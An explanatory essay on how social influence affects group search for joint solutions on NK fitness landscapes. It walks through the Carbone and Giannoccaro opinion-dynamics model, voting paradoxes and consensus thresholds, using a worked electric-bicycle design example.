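# Pressure to agree and the search for good joint solutions: how social influence affects group problem solving

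## Combinatorial problems, rugged landscapes and group search

Social influence is the effect that group members have on one another's choices while they look for a joint solution. Psychologists, management researchers and physicists all study it because it can help or hinder a group. A team designing a product has to agree on one design, but if it agrees too early, it stops looking before it finds better ones. Carbone and Giannoccaro (2015), in *Model of human collective decision-making in complex environments*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off in which members want both a high payoff and agreement, and found that groups decided best under moderate influence. How far that result applies to other groups depends on the problem they face, the form the influence takes and how one scores the outcome.

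The problems discussed here are combinatorial, meaning that a solution combines several choices and the value of one choice depends on the others. Suppose the designers of an electric bicycle still have to choose the motor (strong or weak), the battery (large or small) and the frame (light or sturdy). They can't judge a light frame without knowing which motor and battery it has to carry. A strong motor is a selling point with a large battery, but it would drain a small one in half an hour. Carbone and Giannoccaro give product development, organisational design and business strategy as examples of such problems.

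### The NK model

Researchers usually study such problems on artificial examples, and the NK model is the standard way to generate them. According to *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025), Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed the model in the late 1980s to describe how interacting genes determine an organism's fitness. Management researchers later adopted it to study firms and teams.

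N is the number of decisions, each with two options, + and −. One complete set of choices, such as (+, −, +), is a configuration. There are 2^N configurations, or 8 for three decisions, 4,096 for twelve and more than a billion for thirty. Each decision's contribution depends on K other decisions, where K ranges from 0 to N − 1.

To build a problem, the modeller picks K partners for each decision, usually at random. Each decision then gets a table with one entry for every combination of its own option and its partners' options, 2^(K+1) entries in all, and the modeller fills the table with random numbers between 0 and 1. The payoff of a configuration d is the mean of the N entries that apply to it:

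V(d) = (W_1 + W_2 + … + W_N) / N

Here W_j is the contribution of decision j. The configurations and their payoffs form a landscape, in which the height of a configuration is its payoff and two configurations are neighbours if they differ in one choice.

Changing a single choice alters the contribution of that decision and of every decision that depends on it, of which there are K on average. At K = 0, only one term in the sum changes, so choosing the better option for each decision separately produces the best configuration. At K = N − 1, every term takes a new random value, so the payoff after the change is unrelated to the payoff before it.

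### An example with three decisions

Let + stand for a strong motor, a large battery or a light frame, in that order. Suppose that (+, +, −), a powerful long-range bicycle with a sturdy frame, scores 0.9. Two other designs score 0.7: (+, −, +), a light, quick machine with a short range, and (−, +, +), a gentle tourer. The remaining five combinations all score 0.3. The effect of each decision depends on the other two, so K = 2. With a strong motor, swapping the sturdy frame for a light one lowers the score by 0.6 if the battery is large and raises it by 0.4 if the battery is small.

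A local optimum is a configuration that no single change improves, though a better one may exist elsewhere. The three good designs all qualify, since they differ from one another in two choices and every neighbour of each pays 0.3. (There is a wrinkle. All the neighbours of (−, −, −) also pay 0.3, so no single change improves it either, and under the definition in Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014), in *Local Optima Networks*, which allows ties, it would count as a fourth. But it is a flat spot and no peak, and ties hardly ever occur when contributions are random decimals. The sensible count is three.)

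A designer who starts with (+, −, +), tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 0.7. A larger battery gives (+, +, +), which scores 0.3 because the light frame cannot carry the load. A sturdier frame or a weaker motor also gives 0.3. The design that scores 0.9 is two changes away, so to reach it the designer would have to change the battery and frame together or accept a worse design on the way.

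Much therefore depends on where the search begins. From (+, +, +), each of the three possible changes leads to a different peak. From (−, −, +), both available improvements lead to 0.7. A designer who starts at a random configuration and takes the first improvement they find reaches 0.9 only about three times in ten. Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, similarly concluded that when the landscape has several peaks, an organisation's form at its founding has a lasting effect on the form it ends up with.

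### How ruggedness grows with K

A landscape is rugged when it has many local optima. Ochoa and colleagues generated 30 random landscapes for each of several values of K and counted all their local optima. Each landscape had 18 decisions and so 262,144 configurations.

| K | Average number of local optima | Roughly one configuration in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 43 | 6,100 |
| 4 | 221 | 1,200 |
| 8 | 1,669 | 160 |
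| 12 | 5,270 | 50 |
| 17 | 13,801 | 19 |

The last row agrees with what we would expect when all payoffs are independent. A configuration is then a local optimum if its payoff is higher than those of its N neighbours, which has probability 1/(N + 1), or one in 19 here. The values behind the first row varied widely, with a mean of 43 and a standard deviation of 28. Two landscapes with the same N and K can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, because N and K fix only a landscape's statistical properties. Some simulation studies nevertheless rely heavily on a single randomly generated landscape, such as the one with N = 16, K = 5 and 296 peaks in *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016).

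Higher peaks tend to be easier to find. Ochoa and colleagues traced which peak simple hill climbing reaches from each starting point, and found that the higher a peak is, the more starting points tend to lead to it, with a rank correlation above 0.8 at every K. But the share of starting points that lead to the best configuration shrinks roughly exponentially as K rises.

Chen and Tang proved that, as N grows with K a fixed fraction of N, the highest payoff per decision tends to the same limit whatever that fraction is. In large NK problems, however, ordinary local optima get worse until they are no better than a randomly chosen configuration, an effect known as the complexity catastrophe. So the more decisions depend on one another, the more a group loses by settling on the first peak it reaches.

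### Exploration and exploitation

Most of this literature takes its terms from March's (1991) *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Exploration is trying out new possibilities, and exploitation is adopting or refining the best one known. An organisation that only explores spends effort on experiments but gains little from them, while one that only exploits settles into a stable but mediocre arrangement, as the designer at 0.7 did. March thought that organisations lean towards exploitation because its rewards come sooner and are more certain.

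March's own model shows how early agreement can limit what a group learns. Fifty individuals hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts, and an organisational "code" of norms and procedures also contains beliefs about them. Individuals gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code is updated to match the majority beliefs of those individuals whose knowledge is more accurate than the code. In the end everyone believes the same things, some of them false, and learning stops. The final level of knowledge was highest when individuals adopted the code's beliefs slowly and the code was updated quickly, because slow learners kept their different beliefs long enough for the code to be improved from them.

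The 30 facts in this model are independent of one another, so its landscape is not rugged. Hurried agreement still does damage by wiping out correct beliefs that few people hold. On a rugged landscape, a group that drops a good configuration may also be unable to rebuild it one choice at a time.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on groups of people, AI agents or both, associates diversity and independence with exploration, and conformity and rapid consensus with exploitation. This is a reasonable first classification, but it leaves out that groups can reach consensus in quite different ways, some involving more checking than others.

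### Why averaging does not settle the matter

Instead of searching together, a group can collect independent answers and combine them. This "wisdom of crowds" approach often works when the answer is a single number. In the classic case, from 1907, the average guess in a country fair contest came very close to the true weight of an ox. According to *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, independent errors cancel out when they are scattered evenly around the right answer. Social influence threatens this independence, but the evidence on its net effect is mixed even for single-number estimates. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* lists some studies in which exchanging estimates improved accuracy and others in which it produced herding.

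Errors do not cancel in this way when a group combines configurations. Suppose three designers work alone and each finds a different peak: (+, +, −), (+, −, +) and (−, +, +). They then vote on each component. Two of the three want a strong motor, two want a large battery, and two want a light frame. The vote yields (+, +, +), which scores 0.3 and which none of them proposed. Each designer had a good answer, so there were no errors to cancel, but the vote combined parts that belong to different designs.

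Combining people's solutions can still work in some combinatorial problems. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Combinatorial Problems*, Yi, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) used solutions that 101 people had produced independently to the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. They identified links between points that many people had chosen and assembled these into a valid tour. Over three problems, the average person's tours were 9.3 per cent longer than the shortest possible, the best person's were 2.4 per cent longer, and the assembled tours were 0.2 per cent longer. The 0.2 per cent figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the settings that performed best on these same problems; with the worst settings, the assembled tours were 5.6 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

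The method depends on good solutions having pieces in common. Ochoa and colleagues note that researchers have found the local optima clustered in one region in many travelling salesperson problems and in NK landscapes. Where this happens, popular fragments are a useful guide, but good solutions are not always clustered. For large problems in which K is a fixed fraction of N, Chen and Tang proved that there are exponentially many configurations close to the maximum that disagree with one another on about half of all decisions. A group whose members hold several of these has to choose one and give up the others, and social influence affects that choice.

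### Three things called social influence

Studies use the term for at least three processes, and much of the apparent disagreement between them starts there.

Conformity means moving towards what most others choose, whatever its payoff. Payoff-based copying means adopting all or part of the solution of a member who is doing better. The amount of contact means how many others each member can observe and how quickly a discovery reaches the rest of the group. Modellers usually set it through the communication network.

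If five of six designers hold the 0.7 design (+, −, +) and the sixth has found the 0.9 design (+, +, −), conformity draws the sixth back to 0.7, whereas payoff-based copying draws the five up to 0.9. With little contact, neither happens soon, and the six go on searching mostly alone. Strengthening social influence could therefore help or harm this group, depending on whether it increases payoff-based copying or conformity. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, varied the copying rule and the network separately and found that the effect of each depended on the other.

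A group member may pay little attention to others yet strongly favour the majority when doing so, or attend to others constantly without giving the majority any extra weight. A formula in *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* represents these two aspects of conformity separately. It gives the chance that a member picks an option as a weighted mix of the member's own experience, with weight 1 − σ, and the choices of others, with weight σ. Within the social part, an option that n members hold counts as n^θ. If four of six members hold one option and the other two share the alternative, the social part favours the majority with probability 4/6, or 0.67, at θ = 1, and 64/72, or 0.89, at θ = 3.

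Using a majority as evidence is different from giving in to one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a 2023 review, describes a simulation in which members looked at a few others and copied a solution only if most of those few shared it. Otherwise, they searched alone. Agreement then served as a rough test of quality, because several searchers had to arrive at a solution before it spread. Pressure to agree does not test quality in this way. The word "conformity" covers both, so it helps to check which one members face in each study.

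Payoff-based copying, unlike conformity, requires members to see, or at least guess, how well others are doing. Where this is possible, it seems to matter a great deal. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* (2026) reports experiments in which people tracked moving resources in a three-dimensional environment. Putting people together was not enough for groups to succeed, and the paper traces their success mainly to how selectively members followed others with high payoffs.

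### Three measures of success

Whether the three designers on three different peaks do better than a second team whose members all hold (+, −, +) depends on the measure. If the teams decide by a vote on each component, the second team's joint decision has the higher payoff, 0.7 against 0.3. But the first team has the higher average payoff per member, 0.77 against 0.7, and its best individual solution is also better, at 0.9 against 0.7.

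Researchers use all three measures. Carbone and Giannoccaro score the joint decision, reached by majority on each item, as a fraction of the highest possible payoff. Lazer and Friedman, whose 2007 simulation of communication networks set off a long debate, averaged the scores of all members. Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014), in *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, objected that the average doesn't matter in a task such as finding an effective drug, and counted how often at least one member found the best configuration. Each measure suits some real task. The first suits a committee that must issue one decision, and the third is closer to what matters for laboratories racing to find a cure.

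In March's model, when newcomers absorb the organisation's beliefs quickly, moderate staff turnover improves the knowledge in the organisation's code, because recruits bring in beliefs that the code lacks. But it lowers the average knowledge of individuals, since recruits know less than the people they replace. March also showed why the top result deserves separate attention. An organisation with normally distributed results and a single rival can improve its chance of coming first only by raising its average. As the number of rivals grows, that chance depends increasingly on how widely its results vary, so a practice that makes work more reliable can reduce the chance even as it raises the average.

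When all members currently hold the same configuration, the current solutions of the group, the average member and the best member all score the same. These measures diverge while members still disagree, so the choice between them matters most for groups under weak influence.

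## A model of members who seek both payoff and agreement

Some of Carbone and Giannoccaro's findings depend on their decision to score groups by majority vote. The rest of the model specifies what each member knows about the payoff and how members change their minds.

### What each member knows

Each of the M members holds an opinion, + or −, on all N decisions, so no member deals with only the battery or only the frame. A member's opinions therefore form a complete configuration with its own payoff. A group of six facing twelve decisions has 72 opinions at any moment.

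Members see only part of the payoff. A "competence matrix" D has a row for each member and a column for each decision. The entry D_kj is 1 if member k knows how decision j contributes to the payoff and 0 if not, and each entry is 1 with probability p, the knowledge level. Member k judges a configuration d by averaging the contributions that they know:

V_k(d) = (D_k1 W_1 + … + D_kN W_N) / (D_k1 + … + D_kN)

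The formula would divide by zero for a member who knows nothing. *Collective decision-making on complex landscapes* (Carbone and Giannoccaro, 2015), a shorter conference paper on the model, sets the perceived payoff to zero in that case, so the member just follows the others.

Partial knowledge can mislead designers. Suppose that in the bicycle design (+, +, −) the motor contributes 0.8, the battery 0.9 and the frame 1.0, so the payoff is their average, 0.9. In (+, −, +) they contribute 1.0, 0.2 and 0.9, so the payoff is 0.7. A designer who knows about motors and frames but not batteries estimates 0.90 for the first design and 0.95 for the second, and so prefers the worse one.

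The group as a whole usually knows much more than any one member. With six members, twelve decisions and p = 0.5, a member knows six contributions on average and has a 1 in 4,096 chance of knowing all twelve. But in about five groups out of six, at least one member knows each contribution, so the members together have the knowledge needed to find the best configuration.

### How a member changes an opinion

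Members change one opinion at a time, at random moments. The rate at which a member flips an opinion s on some decision is

rate = ½ [1 − s · tanh(βJ × sum of the others' opinions)] × exp(β′ΔV)

The sum adds up the other members' opinions on the same decision, counting + as 1 and − as −1. ΔV is how much the flip would change the member's own perceived payoff. A rate is a probability per unit of time, so an opinion with a constant rate of 2 would flip after half a time unit on average.

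The first factor represents the wish to agree. It comes from Glauber's 1963 model of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the factor always lies between 0 and 1, and βJ, the influence strength, determines how sharply it responds to the others. In a group of six it takes these values:

| Of the five others | βJ = 0 | βJ = 0.5 | βJ = 1.0 |
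| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all disagree with the member | 0.5 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| four disagree | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| three disagree | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| two disagree | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.119 |
| one disagrees | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| none disagrees | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At βJ = 0, the other members' opinions don't affect how readily a member changes their own. At βJ = 0.5, a member who disagrees with everyone else changes opinion about 150 times as readily as one who agrees with everyone, and at βJ = 1.0, about 22,000 times as readily.

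These values of βJ multiply the sum of the other members' opinions, so the same βJ means more pressure to agree in a larger group. Later papers on the model scale the sum differently. *Criticality triggers the emergence of collective intelligence in groups* (De Vincenzo, Giannoccaro and colleagues, 2017) divides it by the average number of contacts, which is five in a group of six where everyone talks to everyone. De Vincenzo's doctoral thesis, *Emergence and Exploitation of Collective Intelligence of Groups* (2017), therefore labels the 2015 results for βJ = 0, 0.5 and 1.0 as 0, 2.5 and 5.0.

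The second factor represents self-interest. It is above 1 when the flip would raise the member's perceived payoff and below 1 when the flip would lower it. The payoff sensitivity β′ sets the size of the effect. At β′ = 10, the value used in all the 2015 simulations, a gain of 0.1 multiplies the rate by 2.7 and a loss of 0.1 divides it by 2.7. Members still make changes that lower their perceived payoff, but less often. Carbone and Giannoccaro introduced β′ as a measure of how certain the information about payoffs is, while the later papers describe it as the member's confidence in their own judgement. The two interpretations are mathematically equivalent.

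The formula doesn't include other members' payoffs, so the influence is conformity rather than payoff-based copying. Carbone and Giannoccaro nevertheless argue that it moves members towards whoever has the higher payoff, because a member who spots a large gain changes opinion quickly and the others then follow. A member with a good solution is also slow to leave it, and so influences the others more steadily.

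This indirect route has limits. In the group where five fully informed designers hold the 0.7 design and the sixth holds the 0.9 design, the formula with β′ = 10 and βJ = 0.5 makes the sixth designer about twice as likely to join the majority as to win a first convert. A good solution is more likely to spread if members find it before the rest of the group has settled on something else.

### Following the process step by step

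Carbone and Giannoccaro simulate the process with a simplified version of Gillespie's algorithm, which chemists use to simulate random reactions. The computer gives every member random opinions and calculates the rate of every possible flip. It draws a random waiting time whose average is 1 divided by the sum of all the rates. Then it picks one opinion with a probability proportional to its rate, flips it, recalculates the rates and draws the next waiting time. Flips with high rates therefore tend to happen first, but slower ones can still be picked.

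In an example with three fully informed bicycle designers, Ann holds (+, +, −), with a payoff of 0.9, while Ben holds (+, −, +) and Carla holds (−, +, +), each with a payoff of 0.7. With β′ = 10 and βJ = 0.5, every flip lowers the payoff of the designer who makes it, so all nine flip rates are low and the first flip takes about 14 time units on average. The likeliest first flips are Ben's switch to a large battery and Carla's switch to a strong motor, each with a 22 per cent chance, because the other two designers already favour the option being switched to.

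Suppose Ben switches. He now holds (+, +, +), from which one change leads to Ann's design, one to Carla's and one back to his own. The rates of these three flips are roughly 202, 27 and 7, so he joins Ann with a probability of 86 per cent. Without influence, that probability would be 79 per cent, and his chance of returning to his original design would be 11 per cent instead of 3. Social influence has moved him off his peak to a bad design, and the payoff then makes the change that improves it most the most likely one.

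### The simulations and their results

Each simulated group had six members, all in contact with one another, and had to make twelve decisions. Carbone and Giannoccaro compared landscapes with K = 1, 5 and 11, from nearly smooth to completely random. They set p at 0.5 when comparing influence strengths and ran each setting 100 times, with a new competence matrix and new starting opinions each time. They don't mention generating a new landscape for each run, so the 100 runs may share one landscape for each K. That would be a weakness, because landscapes with the same N and K can differ a lot.

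They tracked the payoff of the majority decision, breaking 3–3 ties at random, and the group's consensus over time. They measured consensus by averaging the members' opinions on each decision, squaring the result and then averaging over the decisions. A group that splits 5–1 on every decision scores only 0.44 on this measure, and one that splits 4–2 scores 0.11. A run ended when the averages of both quantities changed little from one stretch of time to the next.

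| Influence strength | Payoff of the group's decision | Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| βJ = 0 | very low | about 0.16 |
| βJ = 0.5 | highest of the three | much higher, but short of full agreement |
| βJ = 1.0 | lower than at 0.5, and slower to settle | very high, and reached quickly |

Groups without social influence reached a consensus of 0.16, about what chance alone would produce. If opinions are independent coin tosses, the expected squared average opinion is 1/M, or one sixth for six members.

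At βJ = 0.5, members agreed on most things but still changed their minds occasionally, and Carbone and Giannoccaro credit this continued exploration for the good results. At βJ = 1.0, the group agreed before it had explored much, and further improvement became slow. When Carbone and Giannoccaro varied βJ more finely, payoff and consensus both rose steeply from zero and then levelled off. Payoff was highest near the point where the levelling off began, when consensus had just set in.

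Ruggedness affected the payoff less than one might expect. The curves for K = 1 and K = 5 were close together, and the payoff was clearly lower only at K = 11. The three influence strengths ranked in the same order on all the landscapes.

### Why groups without influence did badly

At βJ = 0, members cannot learn from one another. Each improves the part of the payoff that they can see and ignores the rest, even if a colleague understands it well. When a member knows none of the contributions that a decision affects, they have no basis for choosing, and their opinion flips back and forth at random. With p = 0.5, this happens about 30 per cent of the time at K = 1 but only about 3 per cent of the time at K = 5, because each decision then affects more contributions and the member is likely to know at least one of them.

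Influence makes up for these gaps in knowledge. A member with no payoff reason to prefer either option will follow the others, while members with a reason will hold their opinion more firmly. *Mimicking the collective intelligence of human groups as an optimization tool* (De Vincenzo, Massari and colleagues, 2018) gives this explanation for why influence helps when knowledge is limited. Knowledge therefore passes between members even though no one explains it.

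The vote adds another difficulty, which would remain even if every member knew everything. In the earlier example, if Ann, Ben and Carla stay at their three peaks and vote, they choose (+, +, +), which has a payoff of 0.3. Such outcomes are usual with six members and twelve decisions. If opinions are close to random, as the consensus of 0.16 suggests, only about 4 per cent of votes produce a configuration that any member holds.

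The same problem occurs in elections. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) considered voters who choose a party separately for president, senator and representative. Their smallest example has the same structure as the bicycle vote. Three voters each pick the Democrat for two of the three offices, and each picks a different pair. Democrats win all three offices by two votes to one, though nobody voted for three Democrats. In another example, with 13 voters, the winning combination is the only one of the eight possible combinations that receives no votes. They also found a real case in the votes that 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County cast on 28 propositions on the 1990 California ballot.

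Brams and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain when such a vote will work. If each combination gains a point for every item on which it agrees with a voter and loses one for every item on which it disagrees, the item-by-item winner is always the combination with the most points. In the bicycle vote, (+, +, +) agrees with six of the nine opinions, whereas each of the three proposed designs agrees with only five. The vote therefore finds the middle of the group, which may be a good solution on a smooth landscape or where the good solutions lie close together, but may be a poor one if it falls between separate peaks.

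Item-by-item voting can go wrong even when the issues are independent, though interdependence makes the outcome worse. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) note that the combined result on independent issues may fail to win majority support. In *Paradoxes of Multiple Elections*, Conitzer and Xia proved that issue-by-issue majority can fall far short of many common voting rules even when voters' preferences on each issue do not depend on the others. Issue-by-issue majority does much better if every voter ranks the issues in the same order of importance and lets a more important issue outweigh all the less important ones.

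### How much of the gain depends on the comparison

Carbone and Giannoccaro compare influenced groups with groups whose members never exchange information and must then combine their solutions by a vote, which often mixes incompatible parts. An obvious alternative baseline is a group whose members work alone and then adopt the best solution any of them holds. The 2015 paper doesn't report that comparison, so the estimates below come from an analysis of its equations and are not the paper's findings.

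Carbone and Giannoccaro derived how often the process visits each state in the long run. A member without influence spends time on each configuration in proportion to exp(2β′V_k), or exp(20V_k) at β′ = 10. At K = 11 all configurations have independent payoffs, which makes the averages easy to work out. For six members without influence, the expected payoffs are roughly as follows.

| Decision rule | Everyone knows everything (p = 1) | Each knows about half (p = 0.5) |
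| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote on each decision | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A randomly chosen member's solution | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| The solution whose holder rates it highest | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| The solution with the highest true payoff | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Best configuration on the landscape | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A configuration chosen at random would also have an average payoff of 0.5. So on the most rugged landscape, the vote loses almost everything the members have found, and picking one member's solution at random would work better. Choosing the best member's solution would bring a fully informed group within 0.06 of the maximum, even with no social influence. On smoother landscapes the vote should lose less, because a configuration that mixes parts of good ones tends to keep some of their value.

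Partial knowledge makes it harder to tell whose solution is best. Members who know few contributions can satisfy nearly all of them, so they tend to rate their own solutions too highly, which is why self-ratings give only 0.65. To get close to 0.71, the members would have to pool what they know at the end and assess all six solutions together. Many committees do this, but the model does not include this step.

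De Vincenzo and colleagues defend the majority rule as practical because groups can use it without asking members how highly they rate their solutions. This is a fair point when nobody can measure the payoff before the decision takes effect, as with a business strategy. It is less convincing for a design team that can build and test several prototypes.

The noise in members' responses to payoff also gives social influence an advantage. At β′ = 10, a single fully informed member is erratic on the larger problems. In the bicycle example, such a designer would hold the 0.9 design 96 per cent of the time in the long run, so three of them would rarely disagree and their vote would do no harm. With twelve decisions and K = 11, the best configuration has 4,095 alternatives, many only slightly worse. The same designer would hold the best one only about 2 per cent of the time.

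Agreement suppresses this noise. When all six members hold the same configuration, the long-run formula adds up their perceived payoffs, so the group behaves like one person with a payoff sensitivity of 60 instead of 10. If one configuration pays 0.1 more than another, a lone member favours it by about 7 to 1, while a group in full agreement favours it by more than 160,000 to 1. On the K = 11 landscape, an idealised group that always agreed and knew everything would hold the best configuration more than half the time, given enough time to find it. Adding up the payoffs also combines the members' partial knowledge. The influenced group therefore seems intelligent partly because it pools knowledge and partly because it averages out errors that more careful individuals would not make.

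A later test, by De Vincenzo and colleagues in 2018, removed both handicaps. They turned the model into an optimisation method for groups of eleven facing 27 or 100 decisions. They raised β′ gradually during each run, so that members explored freely at first and followed the payoff closely by the end, and averaged the results of 200 runs for each setting. Groups with social influence decided by majority, while groups without it were assigned the best solution that any member held.

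When every member knew everything, the stronger baseline, a group without influence, did slightly better than the influenced group on all four problems tested. With 27 decisions and K = 11, it scored 1.888 against 1.853. These scores are on a stretched scale, and on the usual scale from 0 to 1 they are about 0.767 and 0.760. With 100 decisions and K = 15, the scores were 2.799 and 2.660, or about 0.730 and 0.716. De Vincenzo and colleagues attribute the gap to the majority rule, which they say may be less effective than comparing the solutions directly.

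When members had only partial knowledge, the influenced group did considerably better than the group whose members worked alone. This supports the claim that influence transfers knowledge. But the comparison group trusted its most satisfied member, whose estimate was incomplete, and never pooled what its members knew. The result does not show whether influence would also beat working alone and then pooling that knowledge to judge the solutions.

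All these objections concern the rise in payoff from βJ = 0 to 0.5. They apply much less to the fall from 0.5 to 1.0, because strongly influenced members mostly agree, so the vote produces much the same configuration as the best member's. A fairer baseline would therefore shrink the advantage of moderate over weak influence but preserve most of its advantage over strong influence.

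## What sets the best strength of influence

Groups in the 2015 simulations did better at βJ = 0.5 than at 0 or 1.0, but those three values don't show what makes one strength better than another. Carbone and Giannoccaro argue that a group decides best at the threshold where consensus begins to form. Magnets have the same threshold, a temperature above which they lose their magnetism because heat disrupts the alignment of their atoms.

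### The consensus threshold

The derivation leaves payoffs out, so members seek only agreement. Let m be the average opinion on one decision, from −1 to +1. Under the flip-rate formula, a member who hears opinions adding up to S will hold an average opinion of tanh(βJ × S) over time. In a large group S is close to M × m, so the average opinion changes at the rate

dm/dt = −m + tanh(MβJm)

and comes to rest when

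m = tanh(MβJm)

An evenly split group, with m = 0, always satisfies this equation, but whether the split lasts depends on MβJ. For small numbers, tanh x is almost equal to x, so a slight lean of 0.01 draws members towards an average of 0.01 × MβJ. If MβJ is 0.5, the new average is 0.005 and the lean fades. If MβJ is 2, the new average is 0.02 and the lean grows until tanh flattens out, at m = 0.96, or at −0.96 if the group leaned the other way. A solution other than zero exists only when MβJ exceeds 1, so the threshold is βJ = 1/M, which is 0.17 for a group of six, 0.08 for twelve and 0.04 for twenty-four.

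Small groups have no sharp threshold. The values in this table follow from the model's equations without payoffs, not from the paper's simulations.

| MβJ | βJ in a group of six | Consensus in a very large group | Consensus in a group of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
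| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Carbone and Giannoccaro then ran simulations with payoffs for groups of 6, 12 and 24, with K = 5 and p = 0.5. In all three, payoff and consensus rose together at an MβJ of about 1, and the rise was steeper in larger groups.

### The rule for group size

Carbone and Giannoccaro conclude from the threshold that the best number of members, M, is about 1/(βJ). Their results do not fit this rule well. At βJ = 0.5 the rule gives a group of two, but their group of six did well at that strength (MβJ = 3). The group of six did worse at βJ = 1.0 (MβJ = 6).

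The mismatch arises because the formula 1/M gives the strength at which consensus starts to form, while the payoff curve peaked at the strength where consensus stopped rising steeply. Judging by the table, that happens at an MβJ of 2 or 3 in a group of six. So 1/(βJ) is better read as the smallest group in which consensus can start to form. Testing the rule would require comparing group sizes at a fixed βJ, and the paper reports no such comparison.

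The rule also assumes that every additional colleague adds to the pressure on each member. This is plausible for a show of hands, where nine dissenting colleagues are harder to face than three, but less so if people divide limited attention among their colleagues.

### Different scales in the later papers

The later papers make the second assumption when they divide βJ by the average number of contacts. In *The Human Group Optimizer (HGO)*, De Vincenzo, Giannoccaro and Carbone (2016) repeated the comparison of 6, 12 and 24 members on this scale and found the transition near βJ = 1 at every size, so the threshold cannot be used to choose a group size.

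They also give a threshold for groups in which not everyone talks to everyone:

βJ/⟨κ⟩ = −½ ln(1 − 2⟨κ⟩/⟨κ²⟩)

Here ⟨κ⟩ is the average number of contacts and ⟨κ²⟩ is the average of that number squared. A few members with very many contacts raise ⟨κ²⟩ and so lower the threshold. For six members who all talk to one another, the formula gives a βJ of 1.28, or 0.26 on the 2015 scale. The successful run at 0.5 was also well above that.

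The 2017 paper by De Vincenzo and colleagues changes the payoffs as well. Because payoffs are averages over N decisions, they bunch more tightly around 0.5 as N grows. To keep their spread constant, the paper stretches them:

V → 0.5 + √N × (V − 0.5)

With N = 15, the stretching in the 2017 paper turns a payoff difference of 0.1 into 0.39. If members respond to these stretched payoffs, β′ = 10 in that paper makes them about as sensitive as β′ = 39 would in the 2015 paper. This conversion is an inference, because the 2017 paper's formula for perceived payoff does not show the stretching, but the results are consistent with it. Raising β′ above 10 lowered the consensus threshold in the 2016 paper, which does not stretch payoffs, but increased it in the 2017 paper. The same value of β′ therefore seems to describe different kinds of groups in the two papers.

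### Payoff sensitivity and the U-shaped boundary

De Vincenzo and colleagues ran their 2017 simulations on a completely random landscape with N = 15 and K = 14. The groups had 7, 21 or 100 members, all in contact with one another, and in most simulations every member knew everything. Each result is an average over 200 runs. For each value of β′, they looked for the βJ at which payoff and consensus stopped rising, which they called the threshold.

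The threshold first falls and then rises as β′ increases. At β′ = 0, members ignore payoffs and the group agrees on an arbitrary configuration. As β′ increases from zero, less influence is needed for consensus, because fully informed members see the same payoffs and already lean the same way. In a group of seven, the threshold is lowest at a β′ between 5 and 10. At higher values, members hold on to their own solutions, and stronger influence is needed for them to agree.

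On the low-β′ arm of the U, a small increase in influence that takes the group across the boundary produces a large, sudden rise in its payoff. On the high-β′ arm, the rise is smaller and gradual, and it shrinks further as β′ increases.

The bicycle example helps to explain the high-β′ arm. A designer at the 0.7 design (+, −, +) loses 0.4 by switching to a large battery, the first step towards the 0.9 design. The payoff factor multiplies the rate of this flip by 0.14 at β′ = 5, by 0.02 at β′ = 10 and by 0.0003 at β′ = 20. The social factor is 0.5 without influence and cannot exceed 1, so unanimous pressure can at most double the rate. Even with that pressure, a designer at β′ = 20 would take about 3,000 time units on average to switch. Influence can therefore do little to move a confident member off a peak, although it can hold members very firmly to an agreed option.

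According to the model's long-run formula, raising β′ can never lower the average payoff of fully informed members, because it makes them spend more time on the best configurations. But the payoff fell at high β′ in the simulations, because very confident members search too slowly to reach good solutions before the run ends. De Vincenzo and colleagues describe their values as stationary, but they stopped each run when payoff and consensus had changed little for a while, and a group whose members are stuck on separate peaks also meets that condition.

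### When larger groups do better

Whether extra members help depends on β′. At β′ = 5, the transition became steeper as the group grew from 7 to 21 to 100 members. At β′ = 10, larger groups needed stronger influence to reach the transition, which did not become steeper. De Vincenzo and colleagues compared groups of 7 and 21 in more detail and found that the larger group reached higher payoffs at low β′ and lower payoffs at high β′.

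This is probably because members disagree for different reasons at low and high β′. At low β′, much of the disagreement is noise, since members often make changes that lower their payoff, and a larger group averages out more of this noise. At high β′, members disagree because they have settled on different peaks, so a larger group has more fixed positions to reconcile.

As the group grows from 7 to 21 members, the lowest point of the U shifts to a much lower β′ and a slightly higher βJ, so a level of confidence that suits a small team can be too high for a large one. De Vincenzo and colleagues suggest that this could explain why small groups do better in some studies of real teams and large groups do better in others. The hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require studies that measure members' confidence as well as team size.

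Larger groups may also have only a modest advantage at low β′. In the doctoral thesis, De Vincenzo judged the highest payoffs of a smaller and a larger group to be about equal, possibly because the smaller group was already large enough for a problem that every member fully understood. Similarly, in the 2016 optimisation method, where β′ rises during each run, increasing the group from 3 to 15 members improved the result only slightly, and only when p was above 0.3 (N = 18, K = 17).

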